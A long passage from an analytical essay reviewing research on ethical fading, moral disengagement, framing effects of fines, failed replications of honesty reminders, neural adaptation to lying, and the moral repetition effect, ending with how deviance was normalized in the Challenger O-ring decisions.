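Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, ask readers to recommend one of four funds to a client who has a moderate tolerance for risk and wants to invest for the long term. A chart compares each fund's past returns with the stock market's. One fund, Fortitude, has excellent returns and hardly any bad periods, and Rees and colleagues write that most people recommend it. Its returns follow those of a fund that invested with Bernard Madoff, and in the next period it lost 90% of its clients' money.

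The steadiness that should have worried Madoff's investors looks like a further advantage to someone who sees only the attractive average.

The example is good for teaching but weak as evidence of motivated blindness. People who choose Fortitude in a classroom earn nothing from recommending it, and many probably don't know enough finance to find the returns suspicious. A test would have to compare people who earn a commission on the fund with people who don't. The claim that most people choose Fortitude comes from a 2015 paper that Gino co-wrote, and it deserves little weight until it is clear who collected the data and whether anyone else can check them.

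Rees and colleagues also quote a trader who said that he and his colleagues knew the steady gains of Madoff's fund were statistically impossible. "You'd stop yourself from wondering", he added. Rees and colleagues present this as a case of ethics fading from someone's awareness, but the trader describes noticing the problem and choosing not to pursue it, much like the players who didn't click the button. His account may be inaccurate, though, because he gave it after the fraud came to light, when it is easy to remember having been suspicious all along.

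## Ethical fading: euphemism, framing and self-deception

An auditor with a lucrative client has a reason not to see a problem in the accounts. But an auditor can also miss the problem by treating it as a technical question, such as which year a sale belongs in, and never asking whether investors will lose money. Tenbrunsel and Messick called this ethical fading, in which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision and treat it as only a business or technical matter. They thought self-interest usually triggers fading, so it often accompanies motivated blindness. Still, someone absorbed in a hard accounting problem could overlook the investors without having any stake in the answer.

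### How the moral side drops out

González Vicencio's online study notes reproduce the steps of the 2004 paper's argument in long extracts. Something in the situation, such as a monitoring system, prompts people to deceive themselves about what they are doing. They then become less likely to see the decision as an ethical one. Instead, they treat it as a business or legal decision and act on whatever counts as a good reason by those standards.

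When ethics has faded from a decision, people don't consider honesty at all, whereas wrongdoers are usually pictured as weighing it against profit and choosing profit. So even people who sincerely value honesty can act dishonestly. Tenbrunsel and Messick therefore expected ethics training to have limited effect, since it assumes that people do wrong because they don't know enough about ethics.

Tenbrunsel and Messick named four things that make the self-deception easier, including euphemism and a run of small steps. With euphemism, companies say they are "right-sizing" when they lay people off, and call illegal accounting "aggressive." Small steps numb people through repetition. They also work through the induction mechanism, in which each accepted act makes a slightly worse one look acceptable.

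People also make mistakes about causes. They blame individuals and overlook the system, deflect blame from themselves, and judge failing to act less harshly than acting. An auditor who keeps quiet about a doubtful figure can think of the client as the one who lied. Finally, people have a limited view of themselves and others because they see the world from their own position, even when they try to imagine someone else's. An auditor can easily picture losing the client but has to make an effort to picture a pensioner who owns the client's shares.

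Mistakes about causes and a self-centered view can keep people from noticing a moral question in the first place. Small steps and euphemism matter more for escalation because they can make people lose sight of a moral question they had already noticed. For example, an auditor might notice a client's first doubtful sale, agree to call it a "timing difference", and then see later doubtful sales only as timing differences.

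Self-deception is the weak point of the ethical fading account, because people apparently have to know about something to hide it from themselves. Tenbrunsel and Messick acknowledged this paradox and left open whether the process is conscious. If it is partly conscious, there may be no sharp line between an auditor who has lost sight of the ethical issue and one who knows about it and keeps quiet.

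### Not seen, or seen and excused

Moral disengagement, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is the self-justification that Welsh and colleagues used to explain their cheating results. It overlaps heavily with ethical fading, but the two differ in whether the person recognizes an ethical problem. A morally disengaged accountant sees that the accounts mislead investors and excuses it by thinking that every firm does it. An accountant affected by ethical fading doesn't see an ethical side to the decision, and so doesn't look for an excuse.

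Ethical fading and moral disengagement are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Bandura's list of ways to disengage includes euphemism, spreading responsibility across a group, and passing it up to whoever gave the instructions. Rees and colleagues treat the last two as causes of fading, because they think both make the ethical side of a decision less prominent without the person realizing it.

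Moral disengagement could come first and ethical fading later. Someone who had to justify the first inflated invoice to themselves may not think about the tenth at all. Small steps could naturally lead to larger ones this way, but the cheating experiments can't confirm it because Welsh and colleagues asked about excuses too late.

A reminder should help people who have lost sight of the ethical issue more than people who have an excuse for their behavior. People with an excuse need someone to challenge it.

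### What a change of words can do

Most of the evidence on euphemism consists of examples. The Prindle Institute's *The Dangers of Ethical Fading in the Workplace* describes research on U.S. Army officers who had more duties and requirements than they could handle and routinely used deception to satisfy them. The officers called this "hand-waving, fudging, massaging, and checking the box". The researchers concluded that the officers had become numb to the consequences of lying. But "fudging" already means cheating a little, so an officer who uses the word makes the lie sound minor without hiding it. This seems closer to moral disengagement than to ethical fading.

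Experiments show that labels can change behavior. Andrews (2009), in *Investigating the Effects of Rewards and Reward-Based Messages in Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game". Cooperation was more than twice as high in the Community Game.

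Rees and colleagues think that wording like this affects whether people's moral concerns become active. A simpler explanation is that players use the game's name to predict how others will behave. Someone who expects a "Wall Street" opponent to defect may defect in self-defense, even if their moral concerns are active.

Walker and colleagues (2021) found that euphemism can change people's judgments of an act without making the speaker seem dishonest, which may be one reason listeners don't object. But the speaker's own ethics fade only if the euphemism misleads the speaker too, and a military spokesman who says "collateral damage" may know exactly how many civilians died.

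### A small fine that made people behave worse

The best-known experiments on framing come from Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). Participants imagined managing a plant and decided whether to run costly pollution-control equipment, as they had agreed to do. *Stumbling into bad behavior*, a 2011 newspaper article by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, reports that participants who faced a modest fine for breaking the agreement cheated more than those who faced none.

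The 1999 paper attributes this to a change in how people saw the decision. Without monitoring or fines, most participants described it as an ethical decision, while most of those facing such a system called it a business decision. People who saw an ethical decision also cooperated more.

On this account, a fine signals whether a decision is an ethical or a business one, and it gives people who see a business decision a cost to consider. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 90% of people who see an ethical choice comply. Among people who see a business choice, 30% comply with no fine, 35% with a small fine and 95% with a large one. If 70% see an ethical choice when there is no fine, total compliance is 72%. If any fine cuts that 70% to 30%, total compliance falls to about 52% with the small fine but rises to about 94% with the large one.

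The experiments don't show that any participant stopped seeing the ethical side of the decision. Participants picked the description that fit best, and a person can pick "business" while still recognizing that the decision is also ethical. If they answered after making the decision, those who had cheated also had a reason to prefer the business label.

The extra cheating has other possible explanations. Andrews reports an experiment in which Mulder and colleagues (2006) introduced a fine and then removed it. Cooperation then fell below the level in a group that had never had a fine. The researchers thought the fine had damaged people's trust that others would cooperate. An article on the website City Ethics mentions reactance, people's tendency to rebel against limits on their freedom. Lost trust or reactance could lead to more cheating under a small fine even if everyone still saw a moral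 question.

Payment might also change how people see a decision. When researchers asked Swiss citizens whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their town, 50.8% said yes. When the question included an offer of money, support dropped to 24.6%. Andrews notes that the money could have turned a civic question into a financial one. The offer could also have made people think the site was more dangerous.

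Andrews's own experiment gives less support to the idea. Cooperation dropped only to its ordinary level once the rewards stopped, but it should have dropped below that level if rewards had replaced people's better motives for cooperating. Messages about the benefits of cooperating, to the group or to the individual, also raised cooperation, which stayed high after the messages ended.

### Fines that carry blame

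*How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) used the pollution scenario to study what kind of penalty makes people see a choice as a matter of ethics. The question came from settlements by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. From 2012 to 2014 it settled about 90% of its cases without requiring the accused to admit or deny fault. Critics said this turned penalties into a cost of doing business.

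Sooy gave 480 experienced participants either the pollution scenario or one about disclosing bad news to investors. The scenarios varied in the size of the fine, whether the manager or the firm paid it, and whether a settlement required managers to admit fault. When the manager paid, having to admit fault made participants more likely to see an ethical choice and more likely to comply. When the firm paid, participants were already more likely to see an ethical choice than when the manager paid without admitting fault, and requiring an admission had no further effect.

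So a penalty does not always stop people from seeing a decision as a matter of ethics, and a penalty that carries blame may lead them to see it that way. But Sooy measured participants' views of the choice rather than assigning them, so people already inclined to comply may have been more likely to call it a matter of ethics. Requiring personal fault still raised compliance after Sooy adjusted for perceived costs and for whether people saw an ethical choice, so framing does not fully explain the effect.

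### Evidence that people deceive themselves

There is little direct evidence that people deceive themselves about wrongdoing. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes an experiment in which people heard a recorded voice and said whether it was their own. Their answers depended partly on whether they felt good or bad about themselves at the time. Moore thinks the same mental processes help people disown their immoral acts. That is a large inference, because failing to recognize a recording harms no one.

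Rees and colleagues looked for signs of ethical fading in earlier research on negotiation. Negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented information more often than those who could win $1, which looks like ordinary calculation. Rees and colleagues suggest that larger rewards may also focus people on themselves and make them less aware of the ethical side of the decision. Both explanations predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

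Kern and Chugh (2009) found that negotiators who thought in terms of possible losses behaved less ethically than those who thought in terms of gains, but only under time pressure. Someone who had deliberately decided to lie should do so with or without time pressure, so the result suggests a quick, automatic response. It doesn't show that the liars were unaware of lying, because people in a hurry can still know that what they are saying is false.

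Rees and colleagues acknowledged that much still needed to be confirmed by future research, including whether overlooking little white lies leads to more fading and worse behavior later on. They wrote this 15 years after the 2004 paper named small steps as a cause of fading.

### Reminders that did not work

If people stop noticing that a decision is a moral one, a reminder just before they make it should help them notice. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) tested such a reminder in their Ten Commandments experiment, which became one of the most cited in research on deception. They argued that people cheat for gain, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, which involves a kind of self-deception. Thinking about honesty should therefore make them cheat less.

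Participants spent up to two minutes writing down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to work on 20 number grids like the ones Welsh and colleagues used. Two people chosen at random would earn $10 for each grid they reported solving. Some participants tore out the page of grids and kept it, so nobody could check their reports. Among these participants, those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.22 grids, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. When the experimenters could check, participants solved about three, whichever list they had written.

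*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, by Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), describes a failed multi-laboratory replication whose protocol the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, participants who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after listing the commandments (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). The largest reduction in that interval, 0.09 grids, is about a sixteenth of the original reduction of 1.45.

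A second remedy was to have people sign an honesty statement at the top of a form, which Gino, Bazerman and three colleagues proposed in a 2012 paper that has since been retracted. They thought signing first would make ethics more prominent before anyone had a chance to cheat. Kristal and colleagues ran a direct replication of the paper's first laboratory experiment.

| Reminder | People in the original | Original reduction in claimed results | People in the replication | Replication |
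|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Commandments | 229 | d = 0.48 | 4,674 | No reduction (d = 0.04 the other way) |
| Signing first | 101 | d = 1.05 | 1,235 | No significant difference (d about 0.04) |

The original samples include comparison groups, so the comparisons that produced those large effects used even fewer people. The signing replication was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.10. Among people who signed at the bottom, 56% cheated, so there was plenty of cheating to prevent. Signing first made no significant difference to how many people cheated, how much they overclaimed or what travel expenses they reported. The team's five related experiments each had between 408 and 2,522 people.

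Both groups signed the same statement, so the signing experiments tested only the timing of the reminder. Kristal and colleagues made no claim about honor codes, oaths or honesty statements in general.

### How far the failures count against fading

Participants may not have connected the reminders with the decision they faced. Listing commandments is a memory exercise about religion, and it might seem unrelated to number puzzles a minute later. This explanation is less convincing for signing first, because the statement people signed was about the accuracy of the form they then filled in.

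Another possibility is that the reminders failed because people already knew they were acting unethically. Someone who solves three puzzles and claims six knows that the claim is false. In the dot experiments described earlier, constant cheaters rated their own answers as less ethical than other people rated theirs. If people in the puzzle experiments had the same awareness, the failed reminders don't contradict fading, but fading then explains little about the kind of cheating that researchers study most.

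The most damaging possibility is that the reminders did bring morality back to mind and people cheated anyway. Testing this requires a separate measure of whether people saw an ethical issue. The 2012 paper reported that signing first made ethics more prominent, but the evidence came from one small laboratory experiment, and by 2020 its researchers no longer trusted the paper.

The second explanation seems the most likely for most participants, because the claims were so plainly false. The failures are therefore strong evidence against simple, general reminders as a remedy. They are much weaker evidence about an auditor facing an ambiguous rule, who could more easily miss a moral question.

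A defender of the idea of ethical fading could also point out that Tenbrunsel and Messick doubted in 2004 that ethics training would work, because self-deception could override it. Rees and colleagues explain when this happens. Before a negotiation, people expect to behave well, and afterwards they remember having done so, but during it they focus on what they want. By then, an earlier moral lesson may no longer influence them.

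If defenders of the account make this reply, no result with reminders can count against it, because they would take successful reminders as confirmation that morality had faded and failed ones as evidence only that the fading was too strong. They have to say in advance which reminders should work.

Messages about the decision at hand look more promising. In experiments by the economists Dal Bó and Dal Bó, moral messages affected how much players contributed to a group, and the effect lasted when players could punish one another. The messages worked partly by changing what people wanted and partly by changing what they expected others to do. The change in expectations can work even if players don't start to see the decision as a moral one again, since a player may give more because others now seem likely to give. The result of combining messages with punishment also contrasts with the 1999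 result, where a small fine reduced cooperation.

The idea of ethical fading is still widely used. Codreanu (2026) writes in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* that ethical failures in complex organizations more commonly emerge from a gradual loss of moral considerations than from single acts of deliberate wrongdoing. The experiments can't show which is more common, and the framing studies don't show gradual fading. The fines, labels and admissions of fault changed the decision all at once, which is evidence that people's view of a choice can switch, but not that it wears away over a series of small steps. To test for gradual fading, researchers could lead people to the same final act either gradually or abruptly and then, before mentioning ethics, ask them what kind of decision they had just made.

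## Growing used to wrongdoing: emotion, repetition and the brain

An auditor can know that a client is booking sales early, think it is wrong, and still mind it less each year. Tenbrunsel and Messick wrote that repetition numbs people, and other researchers have since tried to measure the numbing directly. Adaptation means responding less strongly to something because of repeated exposure to it. Unpleasant pictures upset people less with each viewing, and wrongdoing might bother them less in the same way, whether they commit it or only hear about it.

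When people repeatedly do wrong, the unease that holds them back may wear off. *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment published in 1964 in which students who took and responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. Counting only the students who responded weakens the comparison, since they may have differed from the others to begin with. But if unease does restrain people and repeated lying dulls it, their lies should grow over time, and their brains should react less to each one.

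### Advice about a jar of pennies

In Garrett and colleagues' brain-scanning study, participants' lies grew over a series of rounds. Each participant met and advised a partner who was really working for the experimenters. In every round, the participant looked for three seconds at a large photograph of a jar of British pennies, worth between £15 and £35, and sent the partner an estimate of the amount. The partner supposedly saw a small picture for one second and used the advice to submit a figure for both of them.

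The partner supposedly believed that both players earned more for an accurate figure. The experimenters told the adviser privately that the real payments changed from one block of 60 rounds to the next:

| Who gained from a figure that was too high | Who lost | Average lie | Did lies grow over the block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | The partner | £7.11 | Yes |
| Both | Nobody | £12.84 | Yes |
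| The partner | The adviser | −£0.16 | No |

In a fourth block, accuracy paid both players, so the adviser had a financial reason to be honest. Garrett and colleagues used each adviser's average estimate for a jar in this block as a baseline, and counted any difference from it in the other blocks as a lie. An adviser who valued a jar at £22 when accuracy paid and £30 when exaggeration paid had lied by £8. The researchers could therefore measure lying without a confession and without mistaking poor estimates for dishonesty.

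Lies could also grow because rewards grew, so the researchers kept the rewards unpredictable. They told advisers that the amount available would vary at random and would not be revealed, and that one randomly chosen round would count for payment. Advisers got no feedback.

### Lies grew when the liar gained

Garrett and colleagues averaged the results of 55 people in this experiment and found that the size of the lie correlated with the round number at 0.66 when the partner lost and at 0.83 when both gained. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because averaging removes most of the noise in each person's advice. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) called the increase small but gradual in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal.

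Advisers hardly lied in the block where lying cost them money, so it could not show whether such lies would grow. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 25 people in which a lie helped only the adviser or only the partner and cost neither of them anything. In half of the blocks, the profitable lie was a low figure instead of a high one. Advisers lied in both situations, but their lies grew significantly only when they themselves benefited. Tiredness, fading attention or a general habit of naming higher numbers are therefore unlikely to explain the growth.

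The pattern is less clear as evidence about guilt. Garrett and colleagues suggest that lying purely for someone else may feel acceptable, which would leave no unease to wear off, but advisers may also see no reason to add another pound for a stranger. If lies grow because guilt fades, those that help both players should grow less than those that cheat the partner, since they should cause less guilt to begin with. Advisers did tell larger lies from the start when both gained, but their lies grew at about the same rate in the two blocks (p = 0.67 for the difference). Growth seems to have depended on the adviser's own gain and not on the harm to the partner.

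Some advisers may not have thought they were deceiving anyone, in which case they had little to feel guilty about. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers revealed that the partner was a plant and asked participants whether they had suspected it. They excluded the ten of the original 35 who said yes, though some of the ten may have claimed a suspicion they never had. In the first experiment, the researchers asked only a vaguer question and excluded one person for suspicion. They asked the vaguer question in the second experiment too, and only three people said yes to it. If suspicion was equally common in both experiments, about 16 of the 55 people in the first had doubts about the partner.

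The experiment also gave everyone the same chance to lie in every round, with no abrupt condition for comparison, so it can't settle the dispute between the bribery and cheating experiments. Advisers may also have lied more because they reasonably learned, over 30 rounds without a complaint, that lying had no bad consequences. Few seem to have planned the increase. When the researchers asked about strategy, nobody in the first experiment mentioned gradually increasing their lies, and only 8% in the second chose that description of their self-serving lies from a list.

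### What the scanner measured

Of the 55 people, 25 did the task in a functional MRI scanner. The scanner tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes a few seconds after nerve cells in an area become more active, so it measures their activity only indirectly. It doesn't record feelings.

Garrett and colleagues looked mainly at the amygdala, a small almond-shaped cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain that responds to emotional events. They chose the area by finding the spots most closely tied to the word "emotion" in a database of 11,406 earlier scanning studies. By choosing it before looking for an effect of their own, they avoided searching the whole brain for a spot that happened to fit.

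Because the lies grew over the block, the researchers couldn't test for adaptation just by checking whether the amygdala's response fell. Instead they gave later lies less weight, multiplying the size of each lie by the number of rounds left and dividing by 100, so a £10 lie counted as 6 in round 1 and as 1 in round 51. If the amygdala adapts, its signal should follow these weighted values even after accounting for the separate effects of time and lie size. It did when the adviser gained at the partner's expense (p = 0.027), but not when lying cost the adviser money.

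Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* reported that activity in the area was initially high when people lied and then declined. The actual result was a change in how strongly the area's activity depended on the size of the lie. Its activity did not fall over time in general (p = 0.94), and its average response across all rounds was not raised.

### A weaker signal, then a bigger lie

The most striking claim in the paper is that a drop in the amygdala's response predicts a larger lie in the next round. For each round *t*, Garrett and colleagues divided the brain signal by the size of the lie in pounds, and then compared two quantities:

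drop in response = signal(t − 1) / lie(t − 1) − signal(t) / lie(t)

growth in lying = lie(t + 1) − lie(t)

When the adviser gained and the partner lost, a larger drop in the amygdala's response was associated with a larger increase in lying (p = 0.021). The drop came before the increase, which is better evidence that it contributed than if the two had only occurred together. But something else, such as the adviser getting comfortable with the task, could still have caused both, because nobody altered the amygdala's response to see whether lying changed.

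The calculation also has a weakness, because the size of the current lie is used to compute both the drop in brain response and the increase in the next lie. An adviser whose brain signal never changes might tell lies of £10, £10, £5, £10 and £10. After the £5 lie, the next lie is £5 bigger only because the adviser has gone back to normal. Scanner signals are measured against a resting level and can be negative. If this adviser's signal is always −1, the drop in response at the £5 lie is −1/10 − (−1/5) = 0.1, so a drop appears to predict a bigger lie even though the brain has not adapted. If the signal is always +1, the false relationship is reversed. The flaw could therefore have helped to produce the result or hidden part of it.

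As a check, Garrett and colleagues paired each person's brain data with someone else's behavior 1,000 times, and the full pattern disappeared in more than 95% of the runs. This shows that the link was specific to each person, but the false relationship would be too, because it comes from the person's own lies. The check would catch the problem only if the researchers divided each person's brain signal by the other person's lies, and it is unclear from their description whether they did.

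The comparison with the block where lying cost the adviser money isn't much help either. That block showed no relationship, but lies in it averaged close to zero, so the calculation divided the signal by very small numbers, some of them negative.

The sample is also small. The estimated link between the drop and the next lie is about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. If the true effect were half the estimate, researchers would need to scan about 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the adaptation idea was intriguing but the results needed replicating in a larger sample, partly to examine the other brain regions that generate and regulate emotion.

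No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the scanner experiment by October 2026. The closest behavioral test is Wu and colleagues' die-rolling study, where lying kept rising only when participants were paid for one randomly chosen round, as in Garrett's experiment. No published concerns about the data in Garrett's paper have turned up. Dan Ariely, a co-author, also co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper on signing first, but that is not evidence about this study, for which Garrett collected the data and analyzed them with Tali Sharot.

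### Guilt, fear or something else

Sharot explained the finding with the example of cheating on taxes. The first time, you feel bad, which limits how much you cheat. By the next time you have adapted, so the feeling limits you less. This explanation assumes that the amygdala signal reflects feeling bad, which a brain scan can't show. The amygdala also responds to pleasant things and to threats, so a drop in its signal could equally mean less guilt, less fear of getting caught or less excitement about the money.

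Garrett and colleagues admitted that they were speculating here. They argued against excitement as the explanation because the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds strongly to rewards, showed no similar adaptation. Engelmann and Fehr thought the randomly varying payments ruled out adaptation to reward. That seems too strong, because advisers knew that a bigger lie would probably earn more, even though they didn't know how much, and they could have got used to that prospect.

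Other scanning studies don't show that the amygdala is a specific marker of guilt about lying. In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, brain activity differed between lies and the truth mainly in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the insula. Activity in the right amygdala instead varied with how much the choice was worth to the participant. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices*, scanned 25 people and found that dishonest choices raised activity in the striatum, which is involved in reward, and in the anterior insula. Garrett and colleagues also saw some adaptation in the anterior insula, though it was less consistent than in the amygdala.

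*Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of the amygdala's functions, offers another interpretation of Garrett's result. It suggests that the amygdala may encode some form of moral standard, which weakens as the lies go on. If so, the scan shows a standard changing rather than a feeling wearing off, and the same data would support the moving reference point as easily as emotional adaptation.

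Engelmann and Fehr suggested testing the link to emotion by measuring bodily arousal as people's lies grow, and by asking people what they feel and whether they know their standards are slipping. If the emotional response is fading, arousal should fall. They also proposed giving people drugs that make the amygdala less reactive. If lies then grew faster, that would be evidence that a weaker amygdala response helps cause the escalation, which correlations from brain scans can't show.

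### Hearing about the same wrong again

The evidence on observers is much stronger and doesn't rely on brain scans. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments, six of them preregistered, with 3,301 people. Participants read descriptions of wrongdoing, such as business misconduct and everyday offenses, and later judged them alongside new ones. They rated the familiar ones as less unethical and less deserving of punishment.

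Reading about the same wrongdoing repeatedly makes it seem only slightly less unethical. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, put the effect at 3 points on a 100-point scale (d = 0.25) in the two of Effron's experiments most like their own. The effect appears quickly. In the one experiment where Effron varied the number of readings, judgments softened between the first and second readings, but not significantly between the second and sixth.

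Laboratory participants read the same few descriptions minutes apart, which is not how people usually hear about wrongdoing. Pillai and colleagues therefore texted people five news headlines a day for 15 days, including invented ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Participants replied to each text with how interesting they found the headline. On day 16, 607 of them rated how unethical the behavior was in eight wrongdoing headlines they had received and eight new ones. They rated the behavior in the repeated headlines slightly less unethical, at an average of 79.4 out of 100 compared with 80.9 for the new ones. The difference was 1.4 points after adjusting for differences between people and headlines (d = 0.12). This was about half the size of the laboratory effect, but it had lasted for at least a day.

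They also varied how often people saw each headline, up to 16 times including the final rating. The ratings fell with the natural logarithm of the number of views, by 0.80 points per unit, which gives these average drops:

| Times seen | Drop compared with a new headline |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 1.1 points |
| 8 | 1.7 points |
| 16 | 2.2 points |

So one earlier encounter makes some difference, and each doubling of the number of encounters lowers the rating by about another half a point. At that rate, bringing a rating of 81 down to the middle of the scale would take about 56 doublings. Pillai and colleagues claim only that repetition makes serious wrongs seem a little less wrong, not that it makes them seem acceptable.

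People felt less angry about the repeated headlines, and this seems to explain most of the change, about two-thirds of it in a statistical analysis. A smaller part came from the wrongs seeming less unusual. But people rated their anger and moral judgment in the same survey, so the judgment could have affected the anger. Participants also found the repeated headlines slightly more believable (51 versus 47 out of 100), which one might expect to make them angrier.

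Changing how people judge is a better test of the emotional explanation. When Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion, the repetition effect disappeared. This suggests that the softening comes from a feeling that people can set aside when asked. It is unknown whether an auditor could do the same without being told to.

The effect also has some independent support. Effron and Raj had earlier shown it for publishing and sharing false news in *Encountering Fake-News Headlines Makes Them Seem Less Unethical to Publish and Share* (2019). *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) reports a conceptual replication of that finding, which tests the same idea with a different method. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected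 any data.

When a scandal keeps coming up because everyone is talking about it, the repetition can also be a sign that other people think it is serious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five registered experiments with 3,939 people, who read about the same corporate wrongs from several sources. Repetition still mostly softened their judgments. When the researchers added that each repeated story had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition no longer softened judgments, although it still dulled people's feelings.

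Two of those experiments appear only in Brady and Effron's online supplement. Repetition lowered ratings by 1.9 points when each headline came from a different news outlet and by 3.1 points when a different social media user had shared it. Asking people to imagine that their ratings would be public did not reduce the effect. In the experiment with news outlets, individual ratings varied by about 25 points around the statistical model's predictions. If that variation follows a bell curve, a shift of 1.9 points would move at most about three judgments in 100 across any given threshold, such as the point at which someone decides to complain. That would make almost no difference to one auditor, but it could mean quite a few missed objections over thousands of audits.

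### Numbness and a moving standard

Unlike a shifting reference point, adaptation doesn't require wrongdoing to grow. If a client's accounts are equally bad every year, the induction mechanism doesn't apply because nothing escalates, but an auditor who adapts will still mind the tenth set less than the first.

Adaptation and a moving reference point are harder to tell apart when an observer objects at first, because the moving-reference model also allows people to come to accept a sudden jump in wrongdoing if it lasts. Repetition without escalation is enough for adaptation, but softer judgments after repetition don't prove that adaptation is the cause.

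The headline experiments avoid this problem because each person rated repeated and new wrongs in the same session, and in the texting study the researchers rotated which headlines were repeated. If reading about corporate misconduct had lowered people's general standard, they would have been more lenient toward the new headlines too, so a lower standard can't explain why they were more lenient toward the ones they had seen. Participants also had no accepted precedent to build on, because they had only said how interesting each text was and hadn't approved anything.

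Instructions also seem to affect the two processes differently. Telling people to judge by reason removed the repetition effect, whereas telling the students in Levari's colored-dots experiments to be consistent did not stop their standard from shifting. The tasks were very different, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The numbing in the headline experiments was specific to the wrongs people had read about. That makes the experiments good evidence of adaptation but limits what they show about slippery slopes, where numbness toward one act has to carry over to the next, slightly worse one. Brady and Effron's headlines gave different versions of the same story, so some numbness carries over to a new description of the same act, but none of these experiments made the act itself worse. Researchers could test whether numbness carries over to worse acts by showing one group the same mild wrong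 ten times and another group ten wrongs of growing severity, then having both judge the same severe wrong. If numbness spreads easily, the first group should be nearly as lenient as the second. If small steps matter because each act looks minor beside the last, the first group should be much harsher.

Welsh's math task came close to this test for actors. Its constant group cheated less often, which is evidence against repetition alone as the explanation. But the students had only three rounds to get used to cheating, while the advisers in the scanner had 60.

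## Slow drift in organizations

The mechanisms described so far work within one person, who compares a new act with the last one, gets used to it, or defends an earlier approval. An organization can drift even when none of this happens to anyone in it. The engineer who accepted the first small flaw may have retired before a successor accepts a large one, and the successor may be faithfully following the job's rules and records.

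### Steps that different people take

Suppose the audit firm assigns a new partner to the client every year. The partner who arrives in year four has no earlier approval of their own to defend and hasn't had time to become desensitized. But the file holds three approved audits, and the latest includes a memo on why the client's aggressive figures were acceptable. The partner can reasonably rely on that memo because its author knew the client better. In the moving-reference model, the reference point is now always the last approved case on file (a = 1), so the partner only has to accept one year's change.

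An employee who joins after a firm's standards have slipped learns the current practice as the rule. Longer-serving colleagues may remember stricter days, but the newcomer has no earlier practice at the firm to compare it with. Newcomers can also be the ones who ask why the firm works this way, though the question is awkward in the first month, and there is usually a memo giving a reason for the practice.

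Pressure to save money and time keeps pushing organizations toward looser standards. Skipping a check saves a day this week, and a manager can see that saving. The added risk is small and uncertain, and any harm will probably come after someone else has taken over. When nothing bad happens, people conclude that they never needed the check.

### Challenger's booster seals

The usual name for this process is the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave it after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) describes how a group comes to treat departures from its own rules as normal because nothing bad has followed yet. Until then, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the dominant explanation for the disaster was groupthink, the pressure on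 members of a close group to agree.

NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. At each joint, a rubber O-ring kept hot gas from escaping, and a second one served as a backup. Vaughan found that the same cycle repeated. Engineers saw a sign of danger, managers officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted.

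The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, traced much of the record in a chapter with the title "An Accident Rooted in History". The main steps were these:

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | In tests, the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable. | Kept the joint, with thicker rings and shims |
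| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inch into a primary ring. | Blamed the protective putty and adjusted it |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged primary rings again. | Accepted damage up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inch, because a ring with 0.095 inch missing had held in the laboratory |
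| January 1985 | After a launch with the joint at 53°F, soot had passed a primary ring. | Called the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed. Gas damaged the backup too. | Imposed a formal constraint on launches in July, then waived it for every later flight |
| January 1986 | Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. | Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA objected |

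The original design allowed for no damage to the shuttle's O-rings. By 1984 NASA had set an acceptable amount, and in 1985 it kept flying after a ring lost nearly twice that amount. "They continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Each decision had an analysis behind it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the repeated fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept coming back.

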